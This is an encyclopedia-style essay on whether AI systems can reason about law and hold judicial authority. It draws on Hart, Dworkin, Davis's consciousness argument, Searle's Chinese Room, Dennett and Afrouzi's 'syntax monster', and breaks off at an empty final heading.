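# Whether AI can reason about law and decide cases with authority

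## Legal reasoning, legal authority and three kinds of machine

Legal reasoning means working out what the law requires in a particular case from statutes, precedents and principles, and giving those as the reasons for the answer. Judges do this in public, and their rulings bind the parties. Programmers have tried for decades to make computers do some of this work, first by writing legal rules as code and later by training models on past cases. The newest attempts use language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate text, including legal opinions. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of these machines reasons about law or only produces the text and result that a lawyer would. They also disagree about whether a machine's ruling could ever bind anyone.

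Machine-written text is already part of English case law. In September 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss of the Court of Appeal said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph into a judgment. He said he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing himself. *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) starts from this episode. In a survey of US federal judges, more than 60 percent of those who responded had used AI in their judicial work (*Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Northwestern Engineering, 2026), but only 1.8 percent had used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents (*Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, LawNext, 2026).

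Birss's paragraph has the same force as the rest of his judgment. If a solicitor had pasted the same words into a letter to a client, they would have bound nobody, so the judge's signature must add something. It adds a check, since Birss knew the area and vouched for the summary, but it must also add something else, because a judge's order binds even when the checking has gone badly wrong. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports on a federal case in which a judge's orders cited invented parties, invented quotations and a case that does not exist. The injunction he had granted stood until three appeal judges dissolved it on 22 October 2026.

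Despite their contents, the orders had legal authority, which is the standing of a ruling to bind the parties because of who made it and how, whether or not it is correct. An AI judge, meaning a system whose output settles a case without a person deciding it afresh, therefore raises three questions. They are whether its result is right, whether it reached that result by legal reasons, and whether it has authority. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. A tossed coin often favours the party who ought to win without using legal reasons, and a law professor can reason faultlessly about a pending case without binding anyone.

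Avery calls the question of authority the "hard" problem, a phrase he adapts from the philosophy of consciousness. Accuracy, bias and transparency are "easy" by comparison, but only in the sense that people can picture what a solution would look like. He contrasts law with surgery, where nobody would ask whether a robot that cleanly removed an appendix had really performed surgery. Law may differ, Avery suggests, because its authority may rest on human practices of deliberating and giving reasons. If so, a machine's word-for-word copy of a judgment might still not be law in the same sense. He leaves the question open. It also touches legitimacy, which researchers who study the public use to mean the degree to which people accept a decision-maker's right to decide, and philosophers use to mean whether that right is justified.

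### Vehicles in the park

Whether a machine can reach its results by legal reasons depends on what judges do, especially when the rules don't settle a case. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. It plainly keeps out a car, but it is less clear whether it keeps out a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that for people to make rules in general words, those words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts. He called these the core. Around it is a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instances but lack others.

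In core cases, a judge can reason by deduction: no vehicles may enter, this car is a vehicle, so this car may not enter. If a bicycle counts as a vehicle, the ban applies to it too, but logic cannot determine whether it does. Facts do not come with legal labels, so, in Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Lawyers call this a hard case, meaning that the existing rules do not settle it and the judge must choose between defensible answers.

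Hart did not think the choice had to be arbitrary, because a sensible judge considers the rule's purpose. A bicycle does no harm if the town wanted quiet, but it may be worse than a slow-moving van if the town wanted toddlers to be able to wander about safely. Some judges write as though no such choice existed. Critics of formalism, the practice of deciding by legal rules and precedents alone, accused these judges of using too much logic. Hart disagreed, because logic had not determined how those judges read the word. They had either picked a meaning without regard to its consequences or quietly followed a policy of their own, usually a conservative one. The American realists of the 1930s had emphasized such influences, arguing that sympathy, policy and ideology influence judges alongside rules. Hart accepted their point about the penumbra but refused to extend it to the whole of the law,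 because a rule must have a core of settled meaning to be a rule.

Others attacked the core itself. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller asked Hart to imagine a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains, Fuller took Hart to be saying that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core, and a truck is clearly a vehicle. Yet hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to cover the memorial. If Fuller was right, a judge needs a sense of the rule's purpose even to recognise an easy case as easy, and a machine that matches words to things would make mistakes even in the core, not only in the penumbra.

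### Fit, justification and Hercules

Hart thought that the judge who rules on the bicycle makes a little new law. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1982) argued in *Natural Law Revisited* that she is still finding out what the law is. He compared judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. A novelist who receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* has to decide what the story so far means and continue it in the way that makes the whole book best, rather than start a different story with a character called Scrooge.

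For Dworkin, a reading of past law must pass two tests. It must fit, accounting for enough of the earlier statutes and rulings without dismissing too many as mistakes. It must also justify them by showing them in their best moral light. The first test can limit how far judges follow their own politics, since a judge who believes in strong consumer rights cannot honestly find them in a long, unbroken line of rulings for manufacturers of defective goods. If two readings both fit well enough, the morally better one is the law. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has the superhuman powers needed to justify the entire legal system at once, from the constitution to the details of accident law, while real judges do a small part of the same job.

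Suppose that earlier judges had kept motorcycles and mopeds out of the park and had let in wheelchairs and prams. Those decisions fit the principle that the rule protects quiet, but they also fit the principle that it protects people on foot from fast machines. The first principle would let the bicycle in, and the second would keep it out. Since both fit the earlier decisions, the judge must ask which makes better moral sense of what the town has done. Dworkin would say that her answer states what the law already was.

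In *Artificial Wisdom?*, the American law professor Joshua Davis (2019) treats the test of fit as descriptive and the test of justification as moral. He thinks computers may soon do better than people on fit, but he suspects that justification requires a first-person perspective, that of a conscious subject who makes a decision and accepts the reasons for it as their own. He also warns against separating the two tests too neatly. A judge who decides how much weight to give a statute's text, as against its history or purpose, is already making both kinds of judgement.

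### Positivists and non-positivists

The disagreement over the bicycle reflects an older one about what law is. Legal positivism, Hart's view, holds that what the law is ultimately depends on social facts, such as enactment, and not on what is morally right. Non-positivism, often called natural law, holds that saying what the law is requires moral judgement, at least sometimes. Positivists think a wicked statute can be valid law, but they do not think that law is beyond moral criticism or that people must always obey it.

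*The Nature of Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2025) traces the later debate. Dworkin pointed out that officials regularly dispute the very tests for what counts as law, and that they argue as if a correct answer existed. This is a problem for the view that agreement among officials fixes those tests. Positivists have replied that such disputes are rare, or that they are really about what the law ought to be. They add that on Dworkin's view an entire legal community could be wrong about its own law merely because it was wrong about morality. "Inclusive" positivists allow that a community can write moral tests into its law, as a constitution does when it forbids cruel punishments, while "exclusive" positivists deny that a moral test can ever settle what the law is.

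If legal positivism is true, a machine could identify the law from social facts without making moral judgements. But even on the positivist account, a judge in a hard case must choose by some standard that the rules do not supply. Hart argued that this standard need not be moral. A court under the Nazi regime, for example, might choose a sentence for its power to terrify the public, and that choice would be intelligent and purposive without being moral. If Hart was right, a machine could decide hard cases by understanding purposes, without moral judgement of its own, although few people would want to be tried by such a court.

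Positivism also offers a plain account of Birss's signature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* summarises Hart's later view that law rests on rules officials actually practise about who may decide disputes, which sources officials must treat as binding and how the law may change. The signature marks the paragraph as the act of someone those rules empower to decide. That helps to explain why his office gives the words their force, wherever he got them from.

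### Three machines at the park gate

A rule-based system is a program in which people have written legal rules as explicit logical conditions. To apply the park rule, a programmer has to define "vehicle" in advance. Hart described such a definition in 1958 when he was mocking the "slot machine" judge, though he doubted that any human judge had ever been quite so automatic. It covers anything that is normally used on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. Run as code, the definition lets the bicycle in, because a bicycle has no motor, and keeps out a child's electric toy car. It also keeps out Fuller's truck, even on its pedestal. The program does give the same answer every time and can list the conditions that led to it. But the programmer still has to make the choice in the penumbra. She makes it without having seen the bicycle, and she makes another such choice with each exception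 she adds later.

Statistical predictors are models trained on the outcomes of past cases to forecast how a court will rule. Given several hundred park rulings, with the weight, speed and noise of each object and perhaps the name of the judge, a predictor might put the chance that a court will exclude the bicycle at 70 percent. One strand of legal realism would have considered such a forecast sufficient. Karl Llewellyn wrote in 1930 that legal rules matter so far as they help people predict what judges will do, though he later called these "unhappy words" and a very partial statement of the truth. A forecast helps a cyclist's lawyer advise her client whether to sue. It is much less useful to the judge, because knowing how similar judges tend to rule doesn't settle how she should rule. A forecast may also be accurate because of something, such as the judge's name, that no one could offer as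 a legal reason.

Given the rule and the facts and asked for a ruling, a language model can write what looks like a judgment without a definition or a table of outcomes. It generates the text piece by piece, each piece depending on the words before it and on patterns learned in training. The text will probably discuss the purpose of the ban and compare the bicycle with a car and a pram. The model will probably also get the memorial right, which the rule-based system could do only if somebody had foreseen the case. Asked for the opposite ruling, the same model can write that just as fluently. It may also cite a precedent that does not exist. A harder question is whether the reasons it gives produced the ruling or only accompany it.

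### From "not yet" to whether it counts

In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2001) answered "Not yet" to the question whether computers could reason about law. He examined HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley that took the facts of a trade-secrets case, ranked precedents by their similarity to it and sketched arguments for each side. Sunstein tried the method on the case of a co-pilot sacked for refusing to fly a plane he thought unsafe. In his example, earlier courts had protected employees who refused to commit a crime, but not one who reported a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau. Two principles fit all these precedents. One forbids an employer to punish a reasonable judgement that lives are at risk, which would protect the co-pilot. The other lets an employer sack anyone who refuses a reasonable, job-related and lawful order,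 which would not. Counting similarities cannot show which principle is better, because a precedent is "close" only in the light of a principle. Somebody has to make that judgement, and HYPO could not. Sunstein left open that later programs might generate rival principles and give grounds for preferring one.

Language models can now supply, in seconds, the argued choice of principle that Sunstein found missing. The strongest models of late 2026 can set out both principles, test them against the precedents, consider how each would affect air safety, recommend one and draft the ruling. They have also proved mathematical theorems that had defeated specialists for decades, so it is hard to argue that they only retrieve and rearrange existing material. Their legal work still contains mistakes, and good drafting is weak evidence of good judgement.

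Judging requires more than that. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) list what a machine in a judge's position would have to get right: which country's law applies, which version was in force when the events took place, what an open term like "reasonableness" means on these facts, and who loses when the evidence is too weak to show what happened. A judge must also reach a decision even when the law is unclear. Linna and Linna thought that the techniques of 2025 could help with narrow parts of this work but would fail where it calls for discretion. They argued from the nature of the task and tested no model, so their list has held up better than their forecast. If a model did meet every requirement on the list, its ruling on the bicycle would be correct and properly reasoned, but the cyclist could still ask why she had to obey it.

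## The argument that legal judgement needs a conscious mind

The cyclist might refuse to obey on the ground that nobody has judged her case, because a program wrote the opinion and judging takes a conscious mind. Davis (2018) developed an early version of this objection in *Law Without Mind*. He imagined a program that predicts legal outcomes better than the most talented and experienced lawyers. He named it Hercules, after Dworkin's ideal judge, because it too could combine more legal sources than any person can. He asked whether it would leave lawyers and judges anything to do.

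Davis's example is a self-driving car about to hit a group of pedestrians. Hitting them would kill many of them and probably spare the car's only occupant, while swerving off a cliff would kill the occupant. Davis assumes that engineers will solve the technical problem of predicting the consequences, but the predictions don't determine what the car should do. He gives a second case in which a seemingly harmless instruction to minimise expected deaths may go wrong. A drunk driver has veered into oncoming traffic while a child is crossing the street. If the car protects the child, the child has a 55 percent chance of surviving and the driver 5 percent. If it protects the driver, the driver has a 95 percent chance and the child 5 percent. Protecting the child saves 0.6 lives on average and protecting the driver saves 1.0, so a car following the instruction would protect the driver and almost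 certainly kill the child. Better estimates cannot settle whether the driver's guilt ought to count.

Hercules is in the same position when the law is unsettled. It might predict that 70 percent of judges would keep the bicycle out of the park and 30 percent would let it in. Having it adopt the most likely reading, an option Davis considers, is itself a moral choice, and a poor one if the majority shares a prejudice. He describes a firm where men harass the women, whose measured performance falls as a result. A program that learns from the firm's records will predict that women perform worse, which penalises them for having been harassed. Hercules could likewise reproduce the bias in a line of rulings, perhaps more thoroughly than human lawyers, who might try to correct it.

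### Legal dualism

Davis's answer is legal dualism, a view he developed partly with the philosopher Manuel Vargas. It holds that the best account of what law is depends on why someone is interpreting it. A scholar describing the law can leave its uncertainty unresolved and set out every reading the sources allow. An investor who wants to buy a company needs to know how likely each reading is and what it would cost. Neither has to decide which reading is morally best, so positivism suits both.

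When the law's sources leave several readings open, a judge has to pick one. She can't do so by predicting her own ruling, because that would be circular, as Hart pointed out. Davis doubts that she does her duty if she merely predicts what an appeal court would say. If she looks to the law for moral guidance, she has to use moral judgement to choose among the readings. Davis argues that, for her, non-positivism is the better account of law.

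Davis explicitly states four assumptions under which people keep a role. The first is that the law often allows more than one reading. The second is that judges and some other interpreters should look to the law for moral guidance. The third is that when they do, and the law is unsettled, they should use moral judgement to settle it. The fourth is that AI cannot make moral judgements, because people must supply its ultimate ends.

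Davis applies his conclusion to lawyers as well as judges. He discusses *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a Californian case about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank made rear-end collisions unusually dangerous. The appeal court held that a car maker can act with malice if it treats compensation for victims as a cost of doing business and leaves a defect in place. Davis thinks lawyers who advise the makers of self-driving cars are in a similar position, and that they shouldn't merely predict liability, because their advice may lead to deaths long before any court reviews it. If positivism were right for every purpose, he expects that human judges would be reduced to something like a jury. Hercules would do the describing and predicting, and leave them any remaining moral questions.

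One of Davis's reasons for accepting dualism is weak. He takes our unease about robot judges as evidence for dualism, which would explain it, and then uses dualism to justify excluding robot judges. Readers who don't feel that unease have no reason here to accept dualism. A larger problem is that dualism is a view about when moral judgement is necessary, so it excludes machines only if we also assume that AI cannot make such judgements.

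*Law Without Mind* supports that assumption by criticising each way of building a moral machine. Programmers could give it general principles, but philosophers don't agree on any. In a 2009 survey of philosophy faculty, 26 percent favoured an ethics of duty, 24 percent an ethics of consequences, 18 percent an ethics of character, and the rest something else. General principles also seldom settle particular cases. The machine could learn from examples, but then people would have to label them, or the machine would have to develop something like feelings, which might lead it to a morality we found unacceptable. Or it could predict the moral judgements of human judges. Davis objects that if machines replaced the judges, there would be no new rulings to learn from, and the predictions would gradually become outdated. The machine would also struggle to separate judges' moral reasons from their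 caution, habits and biases.

Most of these are objections to particular methods, and the methods have changed. In 2018 Davis could write that AI had not learned to make arguments that would persuade a moral philosopher. Language models now write moral arguments on request, and some of those arguments are good. In 2019 Davis made a different claim, that machines lack the kind of mind that moral judgement requires, and better engineering would not obviously answer it.

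### Whether judging needs moral judgement

In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis assumes that AI will eventually master every factual task, including describing the law, predicting rulings and framing persuasive arguments. But if, as David Hume suggested, nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, this mastery need not help with questions of value. "Increasing zero by any factor or exponent still leaves zero," Davis writes. He then proposes that legal practice requires moral judgement, that moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, and that AI cannot attain that perspective. He calls this "the beginnings" of an argument and hedges almost every step. Avery states the position more strongly in his summary, calling the first-person perspective "irreducibly human" and the limit on AI metaphysical.

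Davis argues that legal practice requires moral judgement, and that even exclusive positivists, who deny that morality can be part of the law, accept that judges may need it. Joseph Raz, an exclusive positivist, compared morality to foreign law. A British court sometimes has to apply Polish law without making it part of British law, and a judge may likewise have to apply moral standards that lie outside the law. Scott Shapiro, another exclusive positivist, thinks of law as a kind of plan that lets people who disagree about morality get on with their lives. But he accepts that a judge may need moral judgement to decide whether something was "unreasonable" or "unconscionable", or to extend the plan to a situation that nobody foresaw.

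Davis makes a good case that courts sometimes need moral judgement, whichever theory of law is true. But a positivist can agree and still reject his conclusion, because nothing in Raz or Shapiro implies that a moral judgement must come from a conscious being. A positivist can also narrow the dispute. If a statute requires "reasonable" care, for example, a court might take that to mean the care that people in the community regard as reasonable. That is a social fact, and Davis expects machines to become better than people at describing and predicting moral beliefs. It is unclear how much of a court's work would still need moral judgement. Davis says only that the human role would be at least as large as the role of moral and other value judgements.

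Hart's view that the standard in a hard case need not be moral might suggest that machines could decide such cases. Davis replies that a machine may find evil aims as difficult as good ones, since evil values are like a photographic negative of good ones. That may be so, but it changes the claim, because the machine's difficulty would then lie in choosing ultimate aims of any kind, not just moral ones.

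### Why a moral judgement might need a point of view

Davis's basic reason for linking moral judgement to the first-person perspective is that someone has to make the judgement. This is clearest if moral claims only express preferences, because a preference must belong to somebody. If moral claims can be true or false, he thinks a point of view is probably still necessary, since we don't seem able to detect right and wrong through physics and chemistry. He adds that this would not make morality a matter of opinion, because moral questions may have correct answers that only a conscious being can find.

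He also points to how people build machines that follow moral rules. John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person repeatedly revises general principles and verdicts on particular cases in light of each other. Davis argues that for a machine to do this, people would have to supply the initial principles, the initial verdicts and the rules for resolving conflicts between them. They would have to step in again whenever new circumstances arose, values changed or someone found a mistake in what they supplied.

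One can accept that morality depends on conscious beings without accepting that a judge must be conscious. Davis quotes the American philosopher John Searle, who held that nothing can be important except to a conscious being. If Searle was right, a world without consciousness would contain nothing worth judging. It doesn't follow that an unconscious judge would get things wrong in a world where people can suffer. Someone born unable to feel pain can still tell that it is cruel to burn a prisoner, because she knows what burning does to others. Davis could answer that this person has other experiences to draw on, such as fear and grief, and that a machine may have none. That reply is fair, but it leaves open how much experience a judge needs and what kind.

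The evidence from machine-building has a similar gap, because human judges inherit their moral views too. A new judge learns her principles, along with some mistakes, from parents, teachers and older cases. She corrects a mistake by noticing that it conflicts with her other beliefs. People can find out whether a machine can do this without help by watching how it handles new cases, which does not require a theory of consciousness.

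### Free will and the self

The argument that AI cannot attain a first-person perspective starts from a gap in what science has explained. As far as anyone knows, science can explain what a computer does in purely physical terms, but it has not managed to explain in those terms what it is like to be a person making a decision. Davis suggests that if computers belong entirely to the world that science describes, they may be unable to have such experiences. He considers free will, the unified self and consciousness, and argues that the scientific account of each doesn't fit the way decisions feel to the person making them.

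When people deliberate, they feel that several options are open and that their own thinking determines which one they take. The writer Sam Harris calls this an illusion, because causes that nobody controls produce every choice. He says, for example, that he is ending his book on free will because he is hungry and can think of nothing more to say. Davis doesn't believe him, since nobody plans, writes and revises a book that way. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they chose, and found that the relevant brain activity began well before they were aware of deciding. In further experiments, people seemed able to cancel the movement at a late stage. Davis thinks people can learn from such findings, for instance by distrusting their quick reactions. But a judge still has to decide her case, and hearing that earlier causes have already fixed her ruling doesn't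 help her do it.

The self raises the same difficulty. People feel that they are one person who lasts through time, but brain scientists have found no central controller in the brain, only many processes that run side by side. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact copy of him on Mars. In one version, the original survives the scan but will die within days. The copy has all his memories and feels that he has lived the same life, so an outside observer would find it hard to say why the original has a better claim to be the traveller. The man on Earth will probably take no comfort in this. Davis again concludes that the scientific view may be true, but that a person can hardly live or make decisions by it.

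These puzzles, however, are all about people, including Libet's subjects and Parfit's traveller. If science cannot find a free, unified, conscious self in a human brain, yet we are sure that people have first-person experience, then its failure to find such a self in a computer is little evidence that the computer lacks such experience. The same argument about brains would be that they are physical, that science cannot explain first-person experience in physical terms, and that brains may therefore be unable to have it. Since brains, or at least people, plainly do have it, the argument is no more reliable when applied to machines.

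Davis comes close to saying this. He observes that, for those who think the mind arises from matter, nothing about human biology obviously prevents a computer from supporting one. He could escape the difficulty by arguing that the mind is not physical, but he doesn't commit to that. A more modest defence is that each of us knows from the inside that we are conscious, and we assume the same of other people because their bodies and brains are like ours. A machine may behave like us, but it doesn't have a body and brain like ours. This is a good reason to doubt that today's machines are conscious, but not to think that none ever could be. Boyle (2024), in *The Line*, introduces the subject with a passage from Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, in which Butler makes this point by observing that machines have little consciousness now, but then "a mollusc has not much consciousness" either.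 Avery adds in a footnote that a machine might already be conscious without our realising it, because we understand consciousness so poorly.

### The Chinese Room

Davis's argument about consciousness relies mainly on Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI, which holds only that computers simulate thought and that the simulation can be useful for studying minds (*Chinese Room Argument*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

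A woman who reads only English sits in a locked room. People outside pass her texts in Chinese, including a story and some questions about it. To her they are meaningless shapes, but she has instructions in English that tell her which shapes to write in response to which others. She follows them and passes out answers so good that the people outside take her for a native speaker, though she has no idea what the story was about.

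Searle then compares her with a computer running the same program, which also matches symbols to other symbols by their form. If doing this gives her no understanding of Chinese, it cannot by itself give the computer any. He concludes that following rules for arranging symbols (syntax) is not enough for understanding what the symbols mean (semantics). The woman could likewise respond to the papers in the bicycle case with a careful ruling on the value of quiet in a public park, without knowing that anyone had ridden a bicycle.

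The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the woman is only one part of the system, and the understanding belongs to the whole, including its instructions and notes. Searle answered that she could memorise the instructions and do all the work in her head. The whole system would then be inside her, and she still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say her head could contain understanding that she has no access to, much as no single brain cell understands the language its owner speaks.

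Others grant that the room lacks understanding and suggest what it would need. On the robot reply, the program would understand words if it controlled a machine that could see and handle the things they refer to. Searle said the signals from the machine's camera would reach the woman as more meaningless symbols. On the brain simulator reply, a program would understand Chinese if it copied the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the woman copying the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a vast system of water pipes, and thought this would not produce understanding either. A third group of critics combined these proposals in a robot with a simulated brain and human behaviour. Searle admitted that we would naturally credit such a robot with understanding, but thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program was producing the behaviour.

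The other minds reply matters most for courts. Its argument is that we credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, so we should treat a computer the same way. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. But people who appear before a judge have to detect it, and they have only her conduct in court and her written reasons to go on. The "many mansions" reply is that engineers may one day build machines with whatever lets brains produce minds. Searle had no objection, because he had argued only that a program was not enough, and such a machine would understand because of the powers it shared with brains.

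The Chinese Room is less useful to Davis than it first appears. Searle argued that a machine need not be conscious just because it behaves as though it were. Davis acknowledges in a footnote that Searle did not deny that a machine could be conscious. Searle thought consciousness was a natural feature of the biological brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. The thought experiment alone doesn't establish that. Davis thinks people's reactions to it depend on their starting assumptions, because nobody knows how biology gives rise to a mind.

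Language models don't follow a handwritten rulebook, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on who wrote the rules. In principle the woman could do a model's arithmetic with pencil and paper. If the model used a trillion numerical weights for each word and she did one multiplication a second, a single word would take her more than 30,000 years. That length of time doesn't refute Searle, but it makes it harder to trust our sense of what would or wouldn't be going on in the room.

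### Dennett's reply

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that the Chinese Room persuades people because they picture something much simpler than a program that could really hold a conversation. He also had a more general reason for rejecting Searle's conclusion. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he attacked what he called the Cartesian Theatre, the idea that everything comes together at some place in the brain for an inner self to watch. On his account, many brain processes handle information in parallel, and the sense of a single conscious self is something like a story that they produce. If he was right, humans think without any extra inner ingredient, so a machine wouldn't need one to think as we do.

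Davis makes two objections to the claim that consciousness is an illusion. The first is that the claim seems to defeat itself, because an illusion needs someone to experience it. The second is that the claim is useless to anyone with a decision to make, since a judge who became convinced that she was not really conscious would still have to go about her work in the same way. Dennett's defenders can answer the first objection by saying that the brain misdescribes its own workings, which requires a system that represents itself but no inner observer. The second objection is true but doesn't count against the theory, because a theory can be correct without helping anyone make decisions.

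Avery answers Dennett differently. Even if consciousness is an illusion, he argues, people live inside it. They treat reasons as their own and accept praise and blame, whereas AI systems, in his experience, don't claim to. But what a system says about itself is poor evidence either way, because developers can train a language model to write that it takes full responsibility for a ruling, or that it is only a program and cannot. It means more when a human judge accepts blame, partly because she has a reputation and a career to lose. This difference concerns who can answer for a decision, and it would hold whether or not Dennett was right about consciousness.

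### From consciousness to purposes

Davis's later work relies less on the claim that machine consciousness is impossible. *Of Robolawyers and Robojudges* (Davis, 2022) divides reasoning into instrumental reasoning, which finds the means to a given end, and purposive reasoning, which forms the ends themselves. Davis thought AI still needed a breakthrough in abduction, a form of instrumental reasoning that he loosely equated with common sense. He predicted that AI would make significant progress in abduction but not in forming ends. If so, he argued, we might welcome robot lawyers, whose clients supply the goals, but should resist robot judges.

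The half of this prediction about instrumental reasoning has held up well. The other half is harder to check, because developers train models to pursue goals that people set, so a model that doesn't choose its own ends may only be doing what its makers intended. People don't choose their ultimate ends from nothing either. Davis had conceded to Harris in *Artificial Wisdom?* that the deepest sources of our preferences may be a mystery to us.

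Davis's handbook chapter *AI, Ethics, and Law* (2022) tries to settle only as much philosophy as the practical questions require, and concludes that people may have a continuing role in supervising AI. In *Robojudges*, an article for lawyers, he asks whether people could give AI conscious experiences "similar enough to ours" for it to make reliable judgements, and he describes his answers as preliminary and speculative. According to a note on Davis, by March 2022 he was also writing a book for Cambridge University Press, *Unnatural Law*. The title takes up a joke from 2018 that a machine might be able to interpret only "unnatural law". The question in *Robojudges* treats consciousness as a means to reliable judgement, which raises the question of what consciousness would add if a machine proved just as reliable without it.

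### If nobody could tell the difference

Suppose a human judge and a machine write rulings on several hundred hard cases over twenty years, and no panel of lawyers and philosophers can tell whose moral reasoning is whose. Some of Davis's worries would then have proved wrong. He expected a machine's moral judgements to go stale without human input, preserve inherited mistakes and falter in new situations. A careful reader could detect each of these failings. If none appeared, nobody could defend human judges by arguing that they made better decisions.

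Davis could still say that the machine made no moral judgement, because there was nobody there to make one. This might affect whether it reached its result by legal reasoning. If reasoning from a principle includes accepting it as one's own, the machine only produced the words that such reasoning would produce. But then the conclusion follows from what we mean by "reasoning", and the cyclist could fairly ask what she has lost if the machine did not reason in that sense.

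Suppose doctors discover that a respected retired judge was never conscious. She heard both sides, gave good reasons and changed her mind when counsel showed her that she was wrong. Some of the people she sent to prison might feel cheated, especially if they think punishment ought to express another person's condemnation, but it is much harder to say what ground of appeal they would have. Most courts would probably leave her rulings alone, which suggests that legal authority doesn't depend on a judge's inner life. This is an intuition about a very strange case, and it assumes that she was lawfully appointed, which a machine judge would not be.

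In a footnote to *Law Without Mind*, Davis also suggests that the problem might be who interprets the law, not what conclusions they reach. A democracy might refuse to let machines judge for much the same reason that it might refuse to let them vote. *Artificial Wisdom?* adds the idea that those who impose the law on others must be subject to it themselves. These arguments concern the standing of the decider, so they would apply even to a machine with flawless moral judgement. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) argues that AI judges would necessarily leave an expectation unmet even if nobody could distinguish their decisions from human ones. His argument begins from the difference between finding correlations and reasoning about causes.

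## The argument that correlation is not reasoning from law

Afrouzi argues that neither a correlation nor a cause is a reason why anyone ought to do something, and that a judge owes the parties a reason of that kind. He makes the point with two imaginary judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Both judges are perfectly accurate, so the argument doesn't depend on machines making mistakes.

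### The Martian and the syntax monster

The Martian comes from Dennett, who described several strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. Dennett imagined Martians so good at this that they could predict the Dow Jones index's closing figure from the movements of particles on Wall Street, without seeing any brokers, bids or sales. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act on them. People routinely take this stance towards each other, and can also take it towards a thermostat.

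Afrouzi adds a "syntactical" stance, which predicts texts from other texts. The predictor studies the patterns of characters in everything written so far, gives extra weight to a particular author or type of document, and calculates which characters will come next. His syntax monster does this perfectly. He imagines the Martian and the monster each replacing the human judges in a universe that suits its method, where each can produce, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written.

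Suppose the judgment orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian could truthfully reply only that the positions of certain particles meant a court's printer would have produced those words if a human had been judging. The monster could reply only that certain patterns of characters recur with certain frequencies in certain documents. Neither reply gives Tom a reason why he ought to pay. A human judge who could explain her ruling only by saying she had missed lunch would have failed him in the same way, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could fairly walk off "with a chuckle". Describing the monster from the intentional stance, as though it had weighed Tom's case, would not change how it reached the result.

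The same defect would not matter in every job. If the monster replaced an economist who forecasts markets, nobody would lose anything, because her forecasts also rest on causes and correlations.

To apply this to AI, Afrouzi assumes that future systems will still derive their outputs from statistical correlations. His example is a program that removes hate speech from social media, which he says predicts whether a human moderator would flag a post and doesn't judge whether the post breaks the rule. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found that such programs match people's verdicts better when they learn from judgements about whether a post breaks the rule than from judgements about whether it contains what the rule prohibits. This is because people are more lenient when asked whether a post breaks the rule. Afrouzi accepts that better data improve the forecasts, but says they are still forecasts.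 An AI judge would likewise predict which ruling people would regard as correct, so he holds that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's ruling would not be a judgement.

### How little the argument asks of judges

Afrouzi grants that the machine may understand what it writes and may even be conscious, so the Chinese Room is irrelevant to his argument. He also thinks that, unlike Davis, he need not take sides between positivists and non-positivists. He requires only that a ruling rest on something that could be offered as a justification, even if it doesn't morally justify the ruling. "There is a rule" is enough, even if the rule is bad and the judge applied it mechanically. He thinks even a tyrant's whim would pass. On his account, most legal systems happen to impose this requirement, and it is a good one, but it isn't part of the concept of law. Appeal courts do sometimes overturn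 rulings because the reasons were wrong.

By so low a standard, the oldest kind of legal machine seems to do better than the newest, because a rule-based program that keeps a car out of the park at least contains the rule. Afrouzi limits his argument to systems that learn from data, yet he also uses it to condemn the payment orders that judges in some countries copy from software, and some of that software presumably only applies rules.

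The American law professor Eugene Volokh had already suggested a way round the objection. An AI judge, he proposed, need not explain how it reached its result as long as it could state persuasive reasons for it. Afrouzi replies that those reasons did not decide the case. A bystander could write an excellent justification for a ruling based on the positions of the planets. He thinks this matters most when the law allows several defensible outcomes. No outcome is then right in advance, so the order to pay is right partly because it came from a process people can defend, such as one that decides on reasons. If a human judge reviewed every ruling afresh, the judge's reasons would decide the case, but the machine's ruling would be redundant. An overworked judge might also simply approve it.

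Human judges may not know why they decide as they do, either. Afrouzi answers that this would discredit human courts without making the case for machines any stronger, and that people can still tell much better outcomes from much worse ones. He finds juries a harder problem because they give no reasons. He suggests that jurors settle only questions of fact, or that each has her own reasons and keeps them secret. He isn't sure either answer works, and accepts that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

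### Speed, cost and traffic lights

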